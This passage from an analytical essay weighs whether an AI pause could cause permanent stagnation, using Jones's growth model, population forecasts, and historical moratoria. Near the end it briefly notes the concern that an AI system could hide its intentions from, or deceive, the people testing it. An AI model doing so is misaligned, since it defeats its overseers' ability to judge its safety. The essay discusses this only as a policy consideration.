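Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. In his alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, population and income per person both grow forever. He then asks whether a society heading for an Empty Planet could change course.

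Jones models people who choose how to divide their time between working and raising children. Parents in the model care about their descendants but ignore the chance that a child will discover something that benefits everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best overall. Jones calibrates the model to recent fertility in Europe, Japan and the United States, so that the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year and people spend an eighth of their time raising and educating children. In the best long-run outcome, they would spend 46 percent of their time on this, and population would grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent.

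Fertility subsidies, for instance, might move a society onto this better path, but Jones finds that timing matters. A society that adopts the best policy while technology is still growing by 1 percent a year, or even a quarter of a percent, reaches the Expanding Cosmos. Once growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent, the best policy leads to the Empty Planet instead. By then there is so much knowledge and there are so few people that the ideas an extra child might contribute no longer justify the time it takes to raise one. As the population falls further, this reason for having children gets weaker.

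The word "trapped" overstates the finding, because nothing in the model physically prevents a late recovery. Under the best policy, population growth turns negative when technology is growing by about 0.06 percent a year. Even then, by Jones's equations, technology would speed up again if the population grew by more than about 0.17 percent a year. The society doesn't choose this because Jones judges policies by the welfare of a typical family line and discounts future welfare by 1.1 percent a year, which makes the benefits come too late to be worth the effort. Someone who gives distant generations equal weight, as Bostrom does, would probably choose the recovery. The trap is therefore least convincing for the people who worry most about permanent stagnation, though a real society might well discount the future as Jones assumes.

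The threshold is also a long way off. If technological growth starts at 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, Jones's equations imply that growth takes about 240 years to fall to 0.1 percent. The result also depends on how people trade present consumption against future consumption. Under one alternative assumption about this trade-off, the Expanding Cosmos disappears, so the best policy leads to an Empty Planet however early a society adopts it. The Expanding Cosmos reappears if ideas contribute more to growth.

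### What a fifty-year halt would cost

Jones does not model a slowdown. The calculations that follow extend his formula to one and are not his results.

Suppose that all research stops for T years while the population keeps shrinking at rate η. When research resumes, technology is unchanged, but the number of researchers is e^(−ηT) times what it was, so growth restarts at g₀·e^(−ηT) instead of g₀. After a fifty-year halt with η at 1 percent, growth restarts at about 0.61 percent a year instead of 1 percent. By the formula, this lowers the ceiling from 59 to 41 percent above today's level. The halt loses 39 of the 100 years' worth of research that remained, and technology ends up about 11 percent lower than it would have been. A ten-year halt would lower the ceiling only to 55 percent.

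If the population is stable, the same halt only delays progress. When research resumes, there are as many researchers as before, so technology follows the path it would have taken without the halt, but fifty years later.

A halt can turn into a permanent loss, as with the treatment for ageing discussed earlier. Suppose researchers can develop it once technology is 45 percent above today's level. A stable population would reach that level in about 68 years, or 118 with the fifty-year halt. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would reach it in about 115 years without the halt. With the halt, technology would level off at 41 percent above today's level, and the population would never develop the treatment. If the treatment needed only a 30 percent improvement, the shrinking population would still develop it, but the halt would delay it by about 106 years.

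A halt is more damaging when ideas stay easy to find. The table shows the ceiling for different values of β when growth starts at 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year.

| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Ceiling without a halt | Ceiling after a fifty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0: constant percentage growth per researcher | 172% above today | 83% above today |
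| β = 1: constant absolute gains per researcher | 100% above today | 61% above today |
| β = 3: the value for the whole economy | 59% above today | 41% above today |

A high β lowers the level at which technology stops advancing, but it also means that the research lost to a pause would have added little. People who cite falling research productivity as a reason to fear a pause therefore need to consider both effects.

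The loss is permanent even if the population is not yet shrinking during the halt, as long as it later starts to shrink and never stops. If the population stays constant for fifty years and then shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, humanity has 150 years' worth of research ahead of it. A halt during the first fifty years eliminates a third of that research and lowers the ceiling from 77 to 59 percent above today's level.

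In Jones's model, a halt to research postpones the threshold for a late recovery. Nobody uses up the easier ideas during the halt, so when growth resumes it is faster than it would have been at the same population without the halt. With the figures used earlier, a 50-year halt would postpone the threshold by about 40 years. People would live with worse technology in the meantime, but they would have longer to raise the birth rate.

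A pause on AI would stop only part of research. If it removed a tenth of all research effort for fifty years, and the people affected did no other research, the ceiling would fall from 59 to 57 percent. If they moved to other fields, the loss would be smaller. On these figures, losing human research on AI is a weak reason to oppose a pause. The loss could be much larger if AI would have done researchers' work, because the pause would then also hold back growth in L.

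### What the model leaves out

The model treats all technology as one quantity that gets harder to improve at one rate, but the rate differs between fields. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, while the research needed to keep it growing rose by about 7 percent a year, which implies a β of about 0.2 for chips. If researchers keep finding young fields like this one, progress could last longer than the model predicts. But the estimate for the whole economy covers a period in which computing and molecular biology arrived, and research productivity still fell.

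No one knows whether β will stay the same, either. It was estimated from less than a century of data, and the ceiling depends on it holding for centuries while the number of researchers falls, which has not happened in modern times. The model behind the calculation above also assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall as the population shrank. A long halt might make this worse, since practical skills can disappear when nobody uses them. Jones does not offer the Empty Planet as a forecast, and he mentions AI, the end of death from ageing and the spread of high-fertility groups as developments that could prevent it.

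The ceiling is a level of productivity. The most serious gap is that nobody knows how productive a society must be to reach technological maturity and be able to cure ageing or settle other stars. A few discoveries might matter far more than their effect on output suggests, and some of them could be within reach of an economy 59 percent more productive than today's, even though such an economy sounds nowhere near mature.

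A slowdown therefore causes permanent stagnation in this model only if the level of technology that leads to maturity lies in the fairly narrow range between the two ceilings, which in the main example are 41 and 59 percent above today's level. If the required level is lower, people still reach it, though perhaps a century or more late. If it is higher, they fall short even without a slowdown, and could reach it only if the population stopped shrinking or something other than people did the research.

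## Whether population decline will last and what could replace researchers

In Jones's model, a shrinking population stops progress only if it keeps shrinking. Demographers can forecast the next few decades fairly well, because many of the people who will have children in those decades are already alive. But whether stagnation would be permanent depends on population trends in the centuries after that, which demographers know very little about.

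### Fertility today and the coming peak

Most forecasts start from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*. The latest edition came out in 2024, and the newsletter [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports that budget cuts have delayed the next one until 2027. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, one fewer than around 1990. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the world's population is expected to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

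Other forecasters expect the peak sooner. Pielke's *Birth Dearth or Baby Boom* cites projections by IIASA in Austria, which expects population to peak at 10.13 billion in 2080, and IHME at the University of Washington, which expects a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak in 2056. They judge that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The UN does not expect that until 2036. Its projections do not yet reflect some sudden recent falls, which have taken Thailand's fertility below Japan's and Chile's below Italy's. [Re]Group therefore expects the UN's next edition to move the peak earlier.

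Whichever date is right, a few decades of decline would do little to stop technological progress. The stagnation argument depends on the decline continuing for centuries, and few researchers have tried to project that far. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) projects the population if fertility in every country drifted after 2100 towards a single low rate and stayed there. At 1.2 births per woman, the present rate in East Asia, the world would have fewer than a billion people by 2340, and that number would halve in the next 40 years. Michael Geruso, a co-author of the study, said at the event described in Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from “After the Spike”* (2025) that at 1.6, the present American rate, the population would fall by two-thirds every century.

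These are conditional scenarios without assigned probabilities. A probabilistic forecast shows a much gentler decline. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion* reports the forecast's median as 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300, with a range of 2 to 26 billion in 2300. Kc (2026), in *Humanity after the peak*, projects about 4.2 billion people in 2300 on a middle path and close to 1 billion on a path of sustainable development.

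The speed of decline matters a lot in Jones's model. The table shows his ceiling for three of these paths, assuming that technology is still growing by 1 percent a year when the decline begins and that ideas get harder to find at the rate he uses for the whole economy.

| Population path | Decline per year | Where technology levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, as between 2200 and 2300 | 0.3% | 116% above its level when decline begins |
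| 1.6 births per woman | 1.1% | 55% above |
| 1.2 births per woman | 1.7% | 40% above |

Ageing could also leave fewer of the remaining workers for research, because more of them would have to look after the old. Spears and colleagues calculate that if the world settled at today's European fertility and people still retired at 65, there would be at least six times as many older adults per working-age adult as now.

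### Why birth rates may not recover by themselves

Literary Hub's *After the Spike*, an extract from a 2025 book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, gives the main evidence against the common assumption that fertility will bounce back once populations start to shrink. Since 1950, women's average number of births over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries with good enough records. It has not since risen far enough to stabilize the population in any of them. Lifetime births are a better measure than the annual fertility rate, which dips when women postpone having children and recovers when they catch up, even if they end up with the same number.

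Several explanations of low fertility suggest that it could last. *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* outlines the one that Spears and Geruso favour, which is that raising children takes time from work, travel or leisure, and these alternatives get better as the world gets richer. Across American states, by contrast, fertility trends show no visible relation to how fast housing and childcare costs have risen. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick blame modern life in general, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trends now driving fertility down were negative in 219, with no sign of levelling off. In their abstract in Marginal Revolution, they add that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1".

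The number of countries with policies to raise birth rates grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, but birth rates have not yet recovered in any of the 26 countries. Coercion has little effect in either direction. The *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* describes a graph of fertility in China under the one-child policy, in Romania, which outlawed abortion to raise births, and in several Asian countries that did neither. A reader could not tell from the lines which country had which policy.

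This evidence counts strongly against an automatic recovery within a generation or two, but it is a much weaker guide to the next thousand years. The 26 countries modernized in similar ways during the same seven decades, so they are closer to one independent case than to 26. Israel, a rich OECD country, was still above replacement in 2019, so a modern economy does not rule out larger families. Spears and Geruso think something would eventually break the trend before humanity dwindled to its last two people, though it might be a disaster that made people poorer.

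### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made one of the most specific forecasts of how population decline might end. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, published on Overcoming Bias, he describes a "several century economic decline and innovation pause" that starts in about 40 years. The population would fall, shrinking the economy and reducing innovation, while small, insular religious communities such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews would go on having large families. Rejecting new technology usually puts such groups at a disadvantage, but it would matter less during the pause, when little new technology would appear. They would grow until they made up most of humanity, and the population would rise again.

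*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, or 4.3 percent a year, even though many had left. If that rate continued, there would be more than 8 billion Amish by about 2250. At half the rate, reaching 8 billion would take until about 2490.

Nobody should take that extrapolation literally. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that America could not hold 300 million Amish in small farming communities. They would run short of land, or move to cities and adopt their neighbours' habits, including small families. Another suggested that the low-fertility culture might survive indefinitely by drawing in people raised in high-fertility groups. Either effect would make selection slower and less certain. But selection would stop only if the wider culture absorbed every high-fertility group, including any that had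 become better at keeping its members because the less insular ones had already gone.

It is unclear whether these groups would do any research. In Jones's model, each extra person adds to the supply of researchers on average, but a society whose members leave school at 14 and avoid computers might add almost no researchers. Selection could therefore make the population grow again long before innovation resumed. Hanson's forecast is bleak for people living through those centuries, but he still expects a recovery after the long plateau.

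AI could prevent the pause if it arrived first. Hanson used to expect AI as capable as people to take a long time. A reader commenting on a recent post, in which Hanson treats advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, inferred that he had abandoned his view that such systems were "decades if not centuries away". The only reply was that the post had not mentioned timescales. The forecasts of a pause and of human-level AI are compatible only if AI that can replace researchers is more than about 40 years away, or if people choose not to use it.

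### Centuries or forever

MacAskill's chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* bases its argument on research getting harder and populations shrinking. These trends make a long slowdown plausible, but they do not show that it would be permanent. A civilization could end the stagnation in several ways besides the growth of religious minorities.

One option is to pay parents far more. The *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* quotes a calculation by Hanson, who divided published estimates of what the American government has promised to pay out by the number of citizens and got between 300,000 and 730,000 dollars each. A child who grows up to pay average taxes takes on a share of that burden, so Hanson argues that the government should be willing to spend up to that much for each additional birth. The review points out that the sum shrinks if the child will also claim a pension and medical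 care. Even a fraction of it would be much larger than an ordinary baby bonus, so the failure of small subsidies is weak evidence about what large ones would do.

A second option is to make better use of the people there are. Over the next ten years, according to [Re]Group, more children will be born in Nigeria than in the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. Many of those Nigerian children will never get the education or the laboratory that a talented child in Boston can expect. *Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, argues that less discrimination and a greater focus on innovation could extend the period of rapid progress, though it still forecasts that growth in living standards will eventually decline. Both claims fit the model, in which a tenfold rise in the share of people doing research would make up for a population shrinking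 by 1 percent a year for about 230 years. After that, the share could not rise much further, and the number of researchers would start to fall.

The population could also stop falling at a lower level. Spears and colleagues calculate that it would settle at about 8 billion if fertility began to return to replacement in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the return began in 2175. They stress that the loss from waiting is permanent, and Spears and Geruso estimate it at 8 percent of the final population for each decade. The *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* replies that there is no reason to expect rising fertility to stop exactly at replacement, since falling fertility did not stop there. A society that learned how to raise birth rates could keep growing until it was as large as it wanted to be.

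Even if the population never grows back, Jones's model puts no ceiling on technology once the population stabilizes at a smaller size, because the remaining researchers keep adding to it, though slowly. Suppose the population falls by 1 percent a year until it is an eighth of its present size, roughly a billion people, and then stays there. In the simple version of the model, technology would take about 1,400 years to double, compared with 230 if the population had never fallen.

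Whether it is fast enough depends on how far away technological maturity is and how long humanity survives. If maturity required a tenfold improvement, a billion people would need about 270,000 years to get there. At a natural extinction risk of one in a thousand per century, the top of Ord's range, they would have about a 7 percent chance of surviving that long. A population of today's size would need only 33,000 years and have a 72 percent chance. Geruso and Spears (2023) add that a small population could be vulnerable to threats that a larger one would survive. Low fertility could therefore make a plateau nearly permanent even if the population never fell to zero.

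So population decline by itself makes a plateau lasting centuries quite likely in a world without AI, and an endless one much less so. The plateau would be endless only if no society ever returned to larger families or more research, or if a catastrophe ended civilization before one did. Growth also doesn't need to continue forever, only until a civilization is technologically mature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, on MacAskill's book, notes that at 2 percent a year the world would be 10⁸⁶ times richer in ten thousand years, which is surely far beyond what physics allows.

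### How AI would replace researchers

Jones's equation does not require people to do the research. If a computer program could do everything a human researcher does, including choosing problems and running experiments, a society could keep a fixed number of copies running while its population shrank. Annual research would stop falling, and the ceiling on technology would disappear. If the society increased the number of copies by 3 percent a year, technology could grow by 1 percent a year indefinitely.

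AI research may also feed back on itself. Better technology makes computers cheaper and programs more efficient, so the same budget pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology further. In Jones's main case, progress keeps accelerating if AI research effort grows more than eightfold each time technology doubles. If effort grows more slowly than that, progress slows but does not stop unless effort falls. Even without this acceleration, a steady supply of AI researchers would be enough to remove the ceiling in the stagnation argument.

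However, the supply has to stay steady, so somebody must build power stations, make chips and replace machines that break. If people still did all of this, a shrinking workforce would eventually struggle to keep the AI researchers running. Research can therefore stay independent of population size only if AI and robots also do much of the rest of the economy's work.

Partial automation, by contrast, lets each researcher complete more projects, but the total remains proportional to the number of people because every project still needs human work. If research consists of many equally long tasks, and AI does half of them instantly while people do the rest, each researcher gets through twice as many projects. If AI does 90 percent, each gets through ten times as many. The next table shows the resulting ceiling if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and technology was growing by 1 percent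 a year before AI arrived.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Where technology levels off |
|---|---|
| None | 59% above today |
| 50% | 91% above today |
| 90% | 214% above today |
| 99% | 570% above today |
| All | No ceiling |

Even with 99 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling remains, but an economy almost seven times as productive as today's might well be able to cure ageing. Technology would pass the old ceiling of 59 percent in about a year with 99 percent of tasks automated, and in about ten years with 90 percent. These speeds are unrealistic, because clinical trials and large experiments take time however clever the researcher is. Still, they suggest that AI could make the model's ceiling irrelevant well before it had replaced every scientist.

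The table also shows why the share of a laboratory's research that AI performs can overstate how much AI speeds it up. AI tends to take over the tasks that are easiest to hand over, which may not be the ones that take people longest. If AI did 90 percent of the tasks but those tasks had taken only half of the researchers' time, the researchers would work twice as fast, not ten times as fast. A company that rates its own systems also has to decide what counts as AI doing the work, since a person who corrects every draft still does much of it. The most direct test is whether progress speeds up without more researchers or more money. Even a clear speedup inside AI companies would not show whether the same systems could replace biologists or engineers, whose experiments happen outside a computer.

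Geruso doubts that AI and depopulation will interact as people sometimes suppose. He said at the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's event that whatever happens with AI will happen within years or a decade, while the population is still growing. If he is right and nobody stops AI, the world will find out whether machines can replace researchers long before it runs short of researchers. The stagnation argument, however, concerns the case in which somebody does stop AI.

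### Whether maturity requires advanced AI

Some longtermists claim that without advanced AI, technology will stagnate permanently. They point to problems that people may never solve unaided, such as ending scarcity, managing self-replicating probes or governing settlements that are light years apart. They also argue that AI could speed up research that would otherwise take millennia. They accept that some parts of a good future don't need AI, but think the chance of reaching such a future without it is negligible.

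This is true by definition in one sense, because a world that never learns to build machines as intelligent as people is presumably not fully mature. But such a world could still cure every disease and settle other stars, and then it would have lost little of what Bostrom cares about. The claim matters only if those other achievements are out of reach without AI, and listing hard problems doesn't show that they are. Interstellar settlement would probably have seemed as impossible to a medieval scholar as settlement without AI seems to people who now say that only AI could manage it.

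Opponents of a pause also often claim that stopping AI would be like halting technology itself. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then account for nearly all technological progress, so a ban would eliminate nearly all of that progress. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology among many then, but most later technologies turned out to need it.

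This comparison describes well what a pause would forgo, but it suggests that a pause would stop progress already under way. If AI would have raised growth from 1 percent to 10 percent, a world that bans it still grows at 1 percent. People in 1880 who gave up electricity would still have had steam engines, chemistry and vaccines, and would have kept improving them. The comparison is more accurate for a later pause. Once AI supplied 90 percent of research effort, switching it off would cut the rate of progress to a tenth, and there might be few trained people left to take over. Halting only the development of new systems would have a milder effect, since existing ones could keep working.

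Several things could sustain progress without AI that matches people's general abilities. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, belongs in the middle rows of the last table. It can multiply the output of human researchers, perhaps many times over in some fields, but they still have to do everything else. It could make up for a shrinking population indefinitely only if new tools kept raising each researcher's output fast enough to offset the fall in the number of researchers.

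AI frozen at its present level could also do more than it does now, because companies take years to adopt a new technology. Some people who follow the debate expect that if AI stopped improving in 2027, growth would still rise above 5 percent a year as engineers applied existing systems to robotics. Others strongly doubt this and point out that the usual way to enforce a pause, limiting the supply of advanced chips, would make it harder to train robots. Spreading a fixed technology would raise the ceiling, possibly a great deal, but not remove it, because the gain ends once everyone has the technology. The size of that gain depends on how much AI a pause would leave in use, and proposals differ on this.

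Yudkowsky and Soares place their hopes in human cognitive enhancement. In the model, a single generation of more gifted researchers would act like any other multiplier. To offset a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, each generation would have to produce about 35 percent more research per person than its parents, for as long as the population fell. Genetic enhancement cannot plausibly do that forever, but it might not have to if a few generations of unusually able people could cure ageing or work out how to build AI safely.

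A cure for ageing would be one way out of the plateau. Spears and colleagues found that raising life expectancy to 100 or 120 years hardly changes their projections, because people who live that long still die and have too few children to replace themselves. But if people stopped dying of old age altogether, the population would almost stop shrinking, whatever the birth rate, and researchers could keep working for centuries. A cure for ageing is the standard example of what a slowdown delays, but it could also keep the slowdown from becoming permanent if researchers find it before there are too few of them.

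Slow human research is the last and weakest alternative. Even with a stable population, it may take so long that the main uncertainty is whether humanity survives. Readers could fairly call this stagnation, but it differs from a permanent plateau, and on Bostrom's scale that difference amounts to most of the future's value.

The premise that only AI can make up the shortfall of researchers is therefore plausible if it means that nothing else is likely to keep progress near its present speed while the population falls. It is much weaker if it means that humanity cannot reach maturity without AI.

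Accepting the premise also strengthens the case for a pause. If advanced AI is close enough that governments need a treaty to prevent it, researchers could presumably build it soon after the treaty ended. The UN projects that there will be more people in 2080 than there are now, though they will be older on average, and they would inherit today's chips and methods. If the pause ended then, they could build AI to replace researchers before the shortage became serious. A temporary pause would cause permanent stagnation only if it lasted well into the population decline, or if so much knowledge were lost in the meantime that people could no longer build advanced AI.

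## How a temporary slowdown could become permanent

Under the UN's population projections, governments that lifted a pause on AI in 2080 would still have plenty of researchers to resume the work. The fourth premise of the stagnation argument is that a pause meant to last a few years might last much longer.

### Why governments might keep extending a pause

Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 percent is for an indefinite pause, not permanent stagnation. A ban that governments lifted after fifteen years would count as an indefinite pause. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* defines advanced AI as AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual work for less than 25 dollars per hour of thinking. Barnett considers the possibility that humanity never builds AI, but he doesn't find it particularly plausible.

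He sees three ways an indefinite pause could come about. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could announce a short moratorium and then extend it. Or they could leave AI legal and keep tightening the rules until nobody could afford to build it, which is roughly his account of what happened to nuclear power in the United States.

Barnett expects governments to extend a moratorium by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many safety researchers worry that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded strict proof that a system was not hiding its intentions, Barnett doubts that anyone could supply it within decades, or perhaps centuries.

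A pause could also become more frightening to end the longer it lasts. By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continued while governments banned large training runs, the same budget would buy about 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and about 4,000 times as much after thirty years. The first developers to resume might build systems far more capable than any that people had learned to manage. Governments that foresaw this might delay ending the pause, and each delay would make the eventual jump in capability larger. Supporters of a pause reply that it should stop progress in chips and algorithms too. That would prevent the jump but restrict many more people.

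The people who called for a pause might not be the ones who decide when it ends. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs, or voters who liked the world as it was, would have reasons to keep a ban whatever safety researchers discovered.

### How each generation could leave the decision to the next

A government could also want superintelligence but never get round to allowing it. In a footnote, Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. Whenever she is about to jump, waiting one more minute seems better. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, which means giving far more weight to something unpleasant now than to the same thing slightly later. A government might likewise set a launch date, find the danger too vivid when the day came, and choose another date.

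Bostrom adds that something similar can happen even if nobody is inconsistent, provided that the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. To illustrate with mostly invented numbers, suppose that the leaders are always about 45 and that nine in ten of them live to 70. A successful launch would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years (Bostrom's figure), but any launch has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting does not reduce that chance. The leaders discount future years of life by 3 percent a year.

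| The leaders' choice | Expected years of life, after discounting |
|---|---|
| Launch now | about 23 |
| Launch when they are 70 | about 27 |
| Never launch | about 22 |

The leaders, who are 45, do best by enjoying 25 fairly safe years and then taking the gamble, so they postpone the launch. But by the time they are 70, they have retired, and their 45-year-old successors face the same choice and postpone the launch again. Each generation repeats this, so the ban becomes permanent even though none of them wants that.

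The result is fragile. If the leaders expected life after a successful launch to be a third better than life now, they would do best to launch at once. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination, because a rival could launch first. He worries more about a world in which one dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion, controls the timing.

### Stigma and the absence of an outside world

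Bostrom also thinks that the politics behind a moratorium affect how long it lasts. Officials who impose one as a practical measure can lift it once the reason for it has gone. If a moratorium comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable, evidence of safety may change few minds, and a politician who proposes lifting the ban risks her career for a benefit that others will enjoy. A law could instead permit advanced AI as soon as it met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that legislators would struggle to write criteria that were both sensible and precise enough.

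The attitudes a government instills can persist after it falls. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, where people remained much more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification. Citizens of a regime that had suppressed AI for a century might still distrust the technology after the regime fell.

When only some countries ban a technology, the others provide evidence about whether the fears were right, and their profits give the countries with bans a reason to reconsider. Sometimes outside countries use force. Japan's rulers severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. If a worldwide ban on AI worked, there would be no foreign country to learn from or compete with, which is why Bostrom particularly worries about international prohibitions.

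A company might pause only for as long as its lead lasts and use the time for safety work. In early 2026, Bostrom judged that any lead a developer had amounted to a few months. The company might gain more time by persuading its closest competitor to stop too, but the pause would still be far too short to cause stagnation.

A national moratorium lies between the two. It can last for decades, but foreign developers can continue their work, and the country's own armed forces may too if the law exempts national security. Bostrom regards military exemptions as a serious danger because they could lead to more destructive uses of AI and less public oversight. They would also preserve expertise. Continued foreign and military development therefore makes a pause less useful for safety, but also less likely to end in permanent stagnation.

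Some designs avoid part of this trade-off. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would temporarily stop the leading developers without giving a permanent agency the power to decide when they may resume.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a world police state

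Barnett argues that a loose ban would fail. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, and governments have not even eliminated tax havens, where the reward for breaking the rules is much smaller. Training would also get cheaper. He estimates that human-level AI should eventually be trainable with an amount of computing that cost about a million dollars in 2023. If a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary hardware progress could cancel the increase. Programmers also find ways to do more with the same chips. In computer vision, by one estimate he cites, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. If both trends continued, they would cancel a tenfold price rise in about two years.

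He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Its agents would have to watch small laboratories and suppress the publication of ideas, which most countries protect as free speech. If the regime were stable, people might over the centuries come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable.

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that a regime set up to control certain technologies would extend its control to others. He is responding to a paper in which Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most balls do more good than harm, but a black ball destroys any civilization that draws it, unless that civilization has unusually strong means of prevention. Bostrom suggested that protection against some black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone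 on Earth.

Tabarrok replies that a government with this power would first have to keep it. New industries create new rich people, who then demand political influence, as merchants and manufacturers did in societies that landowners had ruled for centuries. A world government that believed human survival depended on its authority would see every such shift as a threat. It could use its power over dangerous research to block harmless inventions as well, and no rival state would punish it for falling behind. It would also have strong reasons to develop weapons and surveillance AI for its own use.

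If Tabarrok is right, an AI ban could cause a plateau even if humanity could reach technological maturity without AI, because the institution that enforced the ban would hold back everything else. His argument therefore does not depend on the third premise, that only AI can make up for the missing researchers.

Tabarrok's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Feudal rulers resisted change, but no world government has ever existed, and an agency that inspects data centres would not necessarily become one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear materials for decades without governing the countries it visits. Several of Tabarrok's readers also complained that he treats Bostrom's surveillance scheme as a recommendation, when Bostrom says only that it would have one important advantage and also discusses its dangers. Tabarrok's argument applies best to a distant future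 in which anyone could train advanced AI on a home computer and inspectors would have to look everywhere.

That future is not inevitable. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments have few places to watch. A ban would probably also slow the algorithmic progress that Barnett extrapolates, because investors and talented programmers would move to other industries.

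### Three replies to the fear of permanence

The simplest reply is that rivalry weakens bans. Nuclear testing, one of Barnett's own examples of a moratorium that became permanent, supports this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but all three kept testing underground. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

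Another reply is that governments would sooner abandon a pause than accept worldwide policing. One reader of *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely for this reason and thought a pause would raise the risk only slightly. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of people already live in closed autocracies and that several of the most powerful states of the last century were totalitarian. This shows that such states are common, but not that they could combine into one or that democracies would join them. If the reader is right, however, and governments would give up AI restrictions as soon as enforcement became oppressive, a pause might end before anyone had solved the safety problem.

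The third reply is that governments can lift a pause once people agree that AI is safe enough. Another reader of Barnett's essay argued that governments need not wait for proof that every possible system is safe. Researchers could keep working, and governments could permit particular kinds of AI as experts became satisfied with them. Other supporters of a pause expect it to end when the world agrees either that AI is safe or that the remaining risk is worth taking.

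Whether a pause becomes permanent depends largely on who has to agree to end or extend it. If every member of a treaty must consent before work resumes, one hesitant government can keep the ban in place forever. If members can instead withdraw at a few months' notice, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, a government that is impatient to resume work can end the ban by leaving. With a fixed expiry date, the pause ends unless its supporters get it renewed, although legislators can make a habit of renewing it.

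### What happened in earlier slowdowns

The table compares cases that people on both sides of the debate cite, together with the AI companies' own pauses of 2026.

| Technology | What stopped, and who stopped it | How long | What ended it | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Scientists voluntarily put off certain experiments | July 1974 to February 1975; official American rules followed in June 1976 | A conference agreed on safety precautions | Very little; researchers in other countries also held back |
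| Gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous in order to study them) | The US government withheld new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new federal review procedure | Yes, with other funding |
| Supersonic flight over land | The US aviation regulator banned it for civil aircraft | From 1973 | A presidential order in June 2025 told the regulator to repeal the ban | Concorde flew over oceans until 2003; many other countries had similar bans |
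| Nuclear power in Germany | The government shut the seven oldest reactors for three months, then parliament voted to close them all | 2011 onwards; the last reactors closed in April 2023 | Nothing so far | Yes, notably in China |
| Nuclear power in the United States | No formal ban; stricter rules, rising costs and weak demand deterred builders | No new reactor project broke ground between 1978 and 2013 | Federal support for a few projects | Yes, notably in France, South Korea and China |
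| Genetically modified crops | European Union governments stopped approving new ones | 1998 to 2004 | New labelling rules and pressure from trading partners | Yes, on a huge scale in the Americas |
| Human germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Dozens of countries forbid pregnancies from edited embryos; the US Congress blocks applications | In the United States, since 2015 | Nothing so far | One known case, in China in 2018; laboratory research continues |
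| Frontier AI | OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own training and testing | Weeks in August 2026; OpenAI began a wider pause in September with no fixed end | New safeguards, for the August pauses | Yes, at competing companies |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that ends on time. The biologists who called for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. At the Asilomar conference in California, they ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each rank with precautions, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Nobody had to prove that the research was safe. This counts against Barnett's assumption that a moratorium would continue until someone supplied a proof. The comparison is limited, however, because an AI system, unlike bacteria, might deceive the people testing it.

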